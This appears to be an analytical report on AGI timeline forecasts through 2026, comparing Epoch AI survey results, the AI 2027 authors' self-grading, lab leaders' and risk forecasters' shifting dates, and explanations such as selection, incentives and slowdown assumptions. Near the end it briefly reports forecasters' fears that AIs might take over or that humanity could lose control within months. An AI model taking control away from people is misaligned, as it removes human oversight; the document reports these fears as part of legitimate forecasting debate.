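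Most AGI deadlines set in 2024 and 2025 are still to come. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 is among the first to come due. A reader of jessicata's review noted that Anthropic had promised less than it seems to, since the forecast covers tasks that would take a Nobel laureate hours, days or perhaps weeks, while the discoveries that win the prize take years. In June 2026, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* still treated Aschenbrenner's "AGI by 2027" as open. It found strong coding agents but no proof that AI could do research on its own from start to finish.

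Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, has done better with a prediction about what companies would say. In 2025 he expected at least one to claim to have AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. Brockman came close to making that claim at the launch of Astra in September 2026, though he was giving his own opinion.

### Where forecasters expected too little

Forecasts of benchmark scores, by contrast, have often been too low. Lifland moved his forecast from 2060 to 2050 after he and others had badly underestimated MATH and MMLU scores in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts later underestimated coding benchmark scores for 2026.

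Epoch AI has the best evidence on forecasts for a single year. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Most were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

| | Latest figure at the time | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
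| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They overestimated the number of Americans who would name technology as the country's top problem by a factor of more than three. They also underestimated revenue by almost half, which Epoch AI found the most striking result of the survey. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure, but this explains only part of the error. Many of them expected revenue to double or triple. From the true figure of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024,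 that would have given at most $19 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast the year's benchmark results slightly less accurately than people who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance. So the benchmark results, and how well people forecast them, gave very little evidence about whose AGI dates were right. Cotra came third of the 421 forecasters.

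Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Musk's, Amodei's and Altman's errors fit this well, since all three were predicting what AI would be able to do in the world. Revenue doesn't fit, because it grew much faster than even this unusually bullish group had expected, which suggests that customers found AI useful.

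### How the AI 2027 authors grade their scenario

AI 2027 makes enough numerical predictions for its authors to measure how fast events are moving relative to the scenario. For each quantity, they compare the predicted change with the actual change and calculate a pace, where 1 means that events are on schedule and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. They then average the paces and stretch the rest of the scenario's timeline accordingly.

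AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The team averaged by category instead because it thinks the main uncertainty is what AI can do with a given amount of computing power.

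The individual results were very uneven. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario predicted. Among the benchmarks, the worst miss was on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Flaws in the benchmark explain part of the shortfall. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit that found faulty tests in at least 82 of the 500 problems, which would make a legitimate score above about 84% very difficult.

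Two of the grades depend on the team's own earlier mistakes. METR's time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the story, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph the team had shared online, which contained an error. AI's speed-up of research scored badly mainly because the team had overestimated it at the start. AI Futures Project (2026) told a reader that the speed-up in late 2025 was about where the team had believed it was in early 2025. Real progress therefore looked like none, and the team thinks the grade is arguably too harsh.

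Most of the story's descriptions proved accurate, including agents that impressed people in demonstrations but were unreliable in practice. In the story, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the team estimated the real lead at no more than two months.

In August 2026 the team graded the scenario again and got 70–90%, up from 65%. AI had made rapid progress in the meantime, but some of the rise probably comes from a change in what the team counted. It dropped old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which removed the SWE-bench miss.

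Kokotajlo used 75% of the scenario's pace to date the Automated Coder. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The Automated Coder is a slightly lower bar, which the team's figures place around the end of 2026, about 20 months after the scenario came out in April 2025. At 75% of the pace, those 20 months become 27, which gives mid-2027. At 60%, they become 33 or 34, which gives early 2028.

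The calculation assumes that reality will follow the scenario's path at a constant fraction of its speed. Progress in the scenario accelerates as AI takes over research, so the speed-up from AI matters more than the other measures for what happens next. In August that speed-up was far behind the other measures, but three months later METR's estimates from inside Anthropic put it five months ahead of the scenario. Either the pace changed abruptly or nobody had been measuring it well, and both possibilities are a problem for a method that assumes a steady pace.

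The scenario was most clearly wrong about politics and public opinion. In it, China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes acquiring computing power a high priority in mid-2026. The team thought it would probably have heard by August if this had happened. The scenario was roughly right about the gap between the best American and Chinese models, which was about six months in the story compared with four on Epoch AI's capabilities index. In the story, the leading company is also protected against criminal gangs and insiders by then. The team judged that Anthropic and OpenAI did not yet meet that standard because they were not secure against current AI agents.

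Kokotajlo's team made its largest error on public salience, or how much ordinary people care about AI. It had expected many more people to name AI in a survey about important problems, but the survey showed no increase. The team believed that AI had become much more prominent anyway and wondered whether it had picked the wrong measure. A reader replied that the survey was more trustworthy than the impressions of people surrounded by others who follow AI, and the team agreed that its impressions were biased. It also accepted that public attention has little effect on how fast AI improves, so perhaps the category should never have counted toward the pace. Leaving it out would have raised the average and made the projected date earlier.

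## Where did the camps' dates converge, where did they diverge, and why?

The table below compares the camps' dates at five moments. Each cell holds the last date the person or group gave in roughly the eight months up to that moment, and an empty cell means no date is on record. The first column names the milestone, and if a date is for a different one, the cell names that milestone in brackets.

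| | Late 2020 | Late 2022 | April 2025 | January 2026 | Latest (to December 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk: Cotra, TAI | 2050 | 2040 | | | |
| Risk: Kokotajlo, TED-AI | 2030 (point of no return) | 2027 | 2028 | December 2030 | Mid-2029 in April; 2027 in November (SAR) |
| Risk: Lifland, TED-AI | 2041 (weakly general AI) | 2050 (TAI) | 2031 | January 2035 | Mid-2033 in April; 2027 in November (SAR) |
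| Lab: Altman, AGI in his sense | | | Possibly from March 2030 (superintelligence) | March 2028 (automated AI researcher, a goal) | December 2026 |
| Lab: Amodei, powerful AI | | | 2026 or 2027 | Perhaps 2027 | |
| Lab: Hassabis, all human cognitive abilities | | | 2030–2035 | 2031–2036 | October 2028 to October 2029 |
| Lab: Musk, AI smarter than any one person | Before July 2025 | | 2025 or 2026 | 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027, or 2028 |
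| e/acc: Verdon | | | | | |
| Mechanize: Erdil, all remote work | | | About 2055 | | |
| Mechanize: Barnett, growth above 5% a year | | | 2035–2040 | | |
| Metaculus, general AI | About 2070 (second-hand) | | April 2030 | June 2033 | October 2032 |
| AI researchers, HLMI | | 2059 or 2060 | 2042 | | |
| LEAP experts, AGI by their panel's agreement | | | | | 2050 if it comes this century, otherwise about 2057 |

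All the dates in the first two columns come from people who feared AI or from aggregates, except those from Musk, who did not found his own AI company until 2023. Only one camp was giving dates in those years, so the camps could not have agreed or disagreed about when AGI would arrive.

Amodei, who heads a company building AGI, has an earlier date than Kokotajlo, the best-known forecaster of AI catastrophe, in both columns where the two have dates. The difference was about a year and a half in April 2025 and about three and a half years in January 2026. Amodei hedged more than Kokotajlo did, so his dates are not medians, but for most of this period he still expected AGI sooner.

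### Four dates that moved together

The next table shows how the dates from Kokotajlo, Lifland, Hassabis and Metaculus shifted. The figures use the month of each statement rather than the column heading.

| | Late 2020 to late 2022 | Late 2022 to April 2025 | April 2025 to January 2026 | January 2026 to latest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | −1.5 (milestone changed) | +0.4 | +3 | −6 (to April) |
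| Lifland | | −7 (milestone changed) | +5 | −6 (to April) |
| Hassabis | | | +1 | −6 (to October) |
| Metaculus | | About −9 since 2020 | +4 | −1 (to July) |

All four moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, whereas Musk's dates kept moving later in both years. The size of the changes means little over such short periods, but their shared direction is interesting because the forecasts came from two colleagues, the head of a lab and a crowd of about 1,700 people.

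Kokotajlo's and Lifland's last figures are from April because in November they gave dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and only probabilities for TED-AI. Those probabilities still roughly show where each median falls. An author who gives a 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 has a median of 2027 or earlier, and one who gives 35% has a median of 2028 or later. Kokotajlo had the earliest dates in August, so his median is probably back near 2027, where it was in December 2022.

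### FutureSearch's tracker

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found the same pattern in a larger group in spring 2026. Its chart covers 15 forecasters and uses the definition quoted earlier, which concerns purely cognitive work. Each forecaster had to have published at least two precise forecasts, with some measure of uncertainty, for something close to that definition, though the author admitted that the match is loose for some of them.

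The chart rounds the forecasts to four moments (about 2023, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026), which makes the pattern easier to see but hides some of the timing. For example, an update shown under "late 2025" may date from January 2026, when the mood was already starting to change.

From 2023 to early 2025, most of the forecasters moved their dates earlier, though Tamay Besiroglu of Mechanize was an exception. During 2025, only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier, while Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the Metaculus community and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved theirs later. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier.

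Between November 2025 and March 2026, Metaculus's median date for general AI moved earlier, but its median date for weakly general AI moved five months later. The chart uses the general AI question, which is much closer to FutureSearch's definition. That choice is reasonable, but the claim that "everyone" moved earlier depends on it.

The 15 entries also represent fewer than 15 independent opinions. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen wrote AI 2027 together, and Nikola Jurkovic wrote its timelines forecast with Lifland. FutureSearch, which has its own entry, supplied estimates for that forecast. Jurkovic and Cotra both work at METR, and Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize together. More than half of the entries belong to two groups of close colleagues. That makes the agreement in 2026 less impressive, but the two groups' dates are decades apart, so working relationships clearly don't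 fully explain the dates.

### Near dates, opposite conclusions

By late 2026 the lab leaders and the risk forecasters with early dates had converged on roughly 2027 to 2030. Hassabis's estimate moved about four years earlier between January, when his range began in 2031, and October, when it ended in 2029. His definition of AGI is among the strictest, so he may now expect a given level of ability sooner than Lifland did in April.

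Altman's date of December 2026 is just outside this range and refers to a weaker kind of AGI. OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is much closer to what Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast.

The aggregate forecasts were not part of this convergence. In late 2022 Kokotajlo's date was more than 30 years earlier than that of the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts. In April 2025 the gap was 14 years. The newest expert panel's date is again nearly 30 years later than his, though the panel contains different people and was asked about a different milestone. Metaculus's date, 2032, is between the two. Among the accelerationists, Verdon has given no date, and Erdil's, about 2055, is closer to the surveys' dates than to any lab leader's.

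People who agree on the date also draw opposite conclusions from it. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November that if a SAR is coming in 2027, the whole industry should urgently pause and then seek an international agreement. One of their reasons was that China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. Someone else could see the same date and the same fear of China as reasons to go faster. Paul Christiano, whose arguments had helped move Cotra's date in 2022, also called for a pause that month. According to Zvi, Christiano thought AIs might take over within six to 12 months at the current pace. Amodei had asked only for a slower pace, which Jensen Huang and President Trump had rejected.

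The camps therefore disagree mostly about what happens after AGI and whom to trust with it. A near date makes that disagreement more important but doesn't settle it. A late date doesn't settle it either, as Erdil expects automation late but is working to bring it sooner.

### Did everyone read the same evidence?

The simplest explanation for dates that move together is that the forecasters are watching the same things, above all METR's time horizons. Forecasters revise their dates when progress differs from what they expected, so those with similar expectations who look at the same chart will move in the same direction, even if they never speak to each other. For example, in his August 2025 post, described earlier, Greenblatt moved his dates later even though AI had improved faster that year than before, because he had taken seriously the arguments for much faster progress still.

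In 2026 the surprises instead pointed to earlier dates. METR's improved tests showed a faster trend in January, and its November report on Anthropic led many forecasters to change their dates at the same time. Lifland's median for a SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027, and that report influenced the change more than any other document.

But evidence cannot be the whole explanation, because LEAP's experts had nearly all the same public evidence as the AI Futures Project in spring 2026, and their median was about 20 years later. They may have followed the measurements less closely. A more important difference is probably that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI that automates AI research to speed up all later progress. Without that belief, a rising time horizon is evidence of progress in programming, but only weak evidence of when AI will do everyone's job.

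A critic could also reply that the evidence comes from too few sources, and that the people who produce it are too close to the people who use it. Jurkovic, one of the forecasters in the tracker, contributed to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's main update on public models that autumn. The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". If METR's methods are biased, many people's dates are biased in the same direction, and Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google are a reason to suspect such a bias.

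The November report is a better answer to this criticism than it first appears. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Because the result surprised the people who produced it, it is hard to attribute to their wish to find it.

As Zvi pointed out, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more six weeks earlier, in a document on one of its models, and staff at the labs had been saying similar things for months. Many forecasters had evidently been discounting what the labs said about themselves, then accepted much the same claim from an outside organisation. Part of the convergence in late 2026 therefore came from forecasters adopting a view that people inside the companies already held.

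### Who becomes a forecaster, and who stays at a university

People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, worry about it professionally and publish dates for it. Lifland assumed this in 2021, and Cotra described in 2022 how her friends' belief in short timelines influenced her. In Barfield (2025), *Startups and academics clash*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a Cambridge University programme on the future of AI, suggests that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the firms putting the most money into them. Lab leaders and academics could therefore give very different dates even if they are all sincere.

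This selection affects academics too. Researchers who doubt that bigger models will lead to AGI have less reason to leave a university for a lab. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, more than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But doubts about the method don't imply a particular date. In 2025, Hassabis expected AGI within about a decade, though he thought it still needed a breakthrough.

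Selection also makes lab researchers' beliefs weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive. The AI Futures Project explained in April 2026 that it gives their opinions a little weight because, if nobody at the companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that it will happen. That reasoning is sound, but a lab that attracts optimists will contain people who predict early dates whether or not AGI is near, so finding such people is much weaker evidence than finding none would be.

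Selection cannot easily explain why the dates moved. A group chosen for its early dates should have had early dates all along, but mostly the same people moved later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026, within about a year. Forecasters could have copied each other, and some openly deferred to each other. Kokotajlo, for example, moved his date later because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt on coding uplift. Deference makes dates more alike, but it can move them in either direction, and something else has to start each move. Most likely, selection explains much of how early this group's dates are, and the measurements explain most of why they moved.

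### Money and urgency

Many academics favor a simpler explanation, that the labs' dates are marketing. Barfield observed that such predictions help to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and the energy to run them. Kristian Kersting, a leading AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, said that businesses had made these big investments "and they have to pay off". He saw the same motive in the leaders' warnings, arguing that a company that says its technology is too dangerous for anyone else to operate makes the public dependent on the company.

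Kersting's argument explains why the same executives both make promises about AI and warn about it. That also makes it hard to test, because it fits an executive who predicts an early date, writes a frightening essay or perhaps even calls for a slowdown. It is easier to test one part of the argument, whether people with a stake in AI predict earlier dates than the evidence supports.

Several facts count against a pure marketing explanation. According to AI Futures Project, some researchers at the companies have repeated their early dates in private as well as in public, though they were still talking to influential forecasters. While he was Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun said that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI, even though Meta was spending heavily on them. Erdil's company sells training environments to the top labs and would gain from excitement about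 AGI, yet his dates were among the latest in the tracker.

The best evidence comes from Todd, who scored several groups' predictions against the following 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had also underestimated it, and that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of the year, and models reached it in April. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may take years to confirm it.

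Todd is not a neutral judge, since he had published a case for AGI by 2030 that many readers dismissed because they thought he believed the companies' hype. He also scored his own forecasts and found that he had underestimated the pace of progress. The bigger limitation is that most of his examples are benchmark scores and revenue. He notes that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment, as most forecasters expected. The labs' claims have done worst on these economic effects. Altman's agents did not visibly change what companies produced in 2025, and Amodei's prediction about code was too early. Investors and governments care most about economic effects, so self-interest probably distorts claims about them more than claims about what a model can do.

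Interest probably also affects which part of a wide range a speaker quotes, as it may have done with Hassabis.

Campaigners also have an interest in early dates, which make a pause seem more urgent. Lifland and colleagues published a forecast and a plea to stop in the same post. But they moved their dates later throughout 2025, even though this weakened their case and newspapers treated it as a retreat, which makes it unlikely that they chose their dates for effect. Bias in their inputs, such as how impressive a new model seems, is a fairer concern, and they have said they cannot rule it out.

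### One belief in two camps?

Some critics think that risk advocates and accelerationists share a deeper agreement despite their quarrel. The fullest version of this argument is a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build AGI comes largely from these movements, whose roots they trace to twentieth-century eugenics, and that researchers talk about "safe AGI" without seriously asking whether anyone should build it. Torres has extended the argument to effective accelerationism, treating its dispute with effective altruists as a disagreement between closely related movements.

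The table gives little support to the idea that risk advocates and accelerationists share a belief in imminent AGI. Verdon has no date in any column, and he rejects the idea of AGI as a single event. The accelerationists who do give dates, Erdil and Barnett, expected large changes decades or at least ten years away. Many risk advocates didn't believe in imminent AGI either. Cotra's median was 2050 in 2020 and Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, yet both already thought the danger was worth working on. The belief that AGI is close fits the risk forecasters and lab leaders of late 2026 quite well, but their agreement is recent.

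All the camps share the weaker belief that AGI is possible and would matter more than almost anything else. But the experts on LEAP's panel largely share it too, since they gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. The panel includes economists and policy researchers with no connection to these movements, so the belief can't be good evidence of a common ideology.

None of this refutes the paper's main argument, which concerns values and history and can't be tested with a list of dates. Gebru and Torres are more convincing when they complain that AGI is undefined. They argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose but cannot properly test an undefined one for safety. The lack of a definition also makes the dates hard to compare. Hardly any two rows of the table use the same milestone, so Altman could expect AGI in 2026 and Hassabis in 2028 or 2029 even if they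 agreed about what any machine will be able to do.

### Dates that assume nobody slows down

Since the middle of 2026, the dates have become harder to compare for another reason. Lifland and colleagues have assumed since August that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, but in September Amodei called for a slowdown, and other lab leaders supported him.

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. In December 2026, a forecaster thinks that if nobody slows down, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 70% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2029. She also thinks there is a 40% chance of a slowdown that pushes each of those dates back by two years.

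| By the end of | No slowdown | Two-year slowdown | Overall (60% and 40%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| 2028 | 70% | 0% | 42% |
| 2029 | 80% | 50% | 68% |

Her median is the end of 2027 if she assumes no slowdown and about April 2029 if she allows for one. She can truthfully give either date, though they are 16 months apart. A reader who compares her first date with another person's second will think the two disagree about AI when they disagree only about politics, or not at all.

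Many dates don't come with such a condition. Hassabis gave his October date the month after his company backed the slowdown, and it's unclear whether he allowed for a slowdown. Amodei, who asked for it, has no new date on record since January. Metaculus's forecasters are predicting what will actually happen, so their median should include the chance of a pause, while the AI Futures Project's median now leaves it out. This difference may explain some of the several-year gap between the two medians, and the gap will grow if a pause becomes more likely.

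The AI Futures Project could give both kinds of date. Its model now simulates the training of the leading AI, so the team can estimate how limits on computing power would delay each milestone. If it published the two forecasts side by side, readers could see how much of a later date came from policy.

Forecasters who campaign for a pause are trying to prevent the uninterrupted AI development that their forecasts assume. In the best case for Lifland and his colleagues, governments and companies would take the 2027 date seriously enough to stop development, and nobody would find out whether the date was right.

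The events that people are dating have also shifted. In November, Lifland said he was very worried that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within three to 12 months. That statement is about power, so it can't be listed with dates for TED-AI. In a reply quoted by Zvi, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon pointed out that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for human extinction, while others mean something milder, such as people gradually losing influence.
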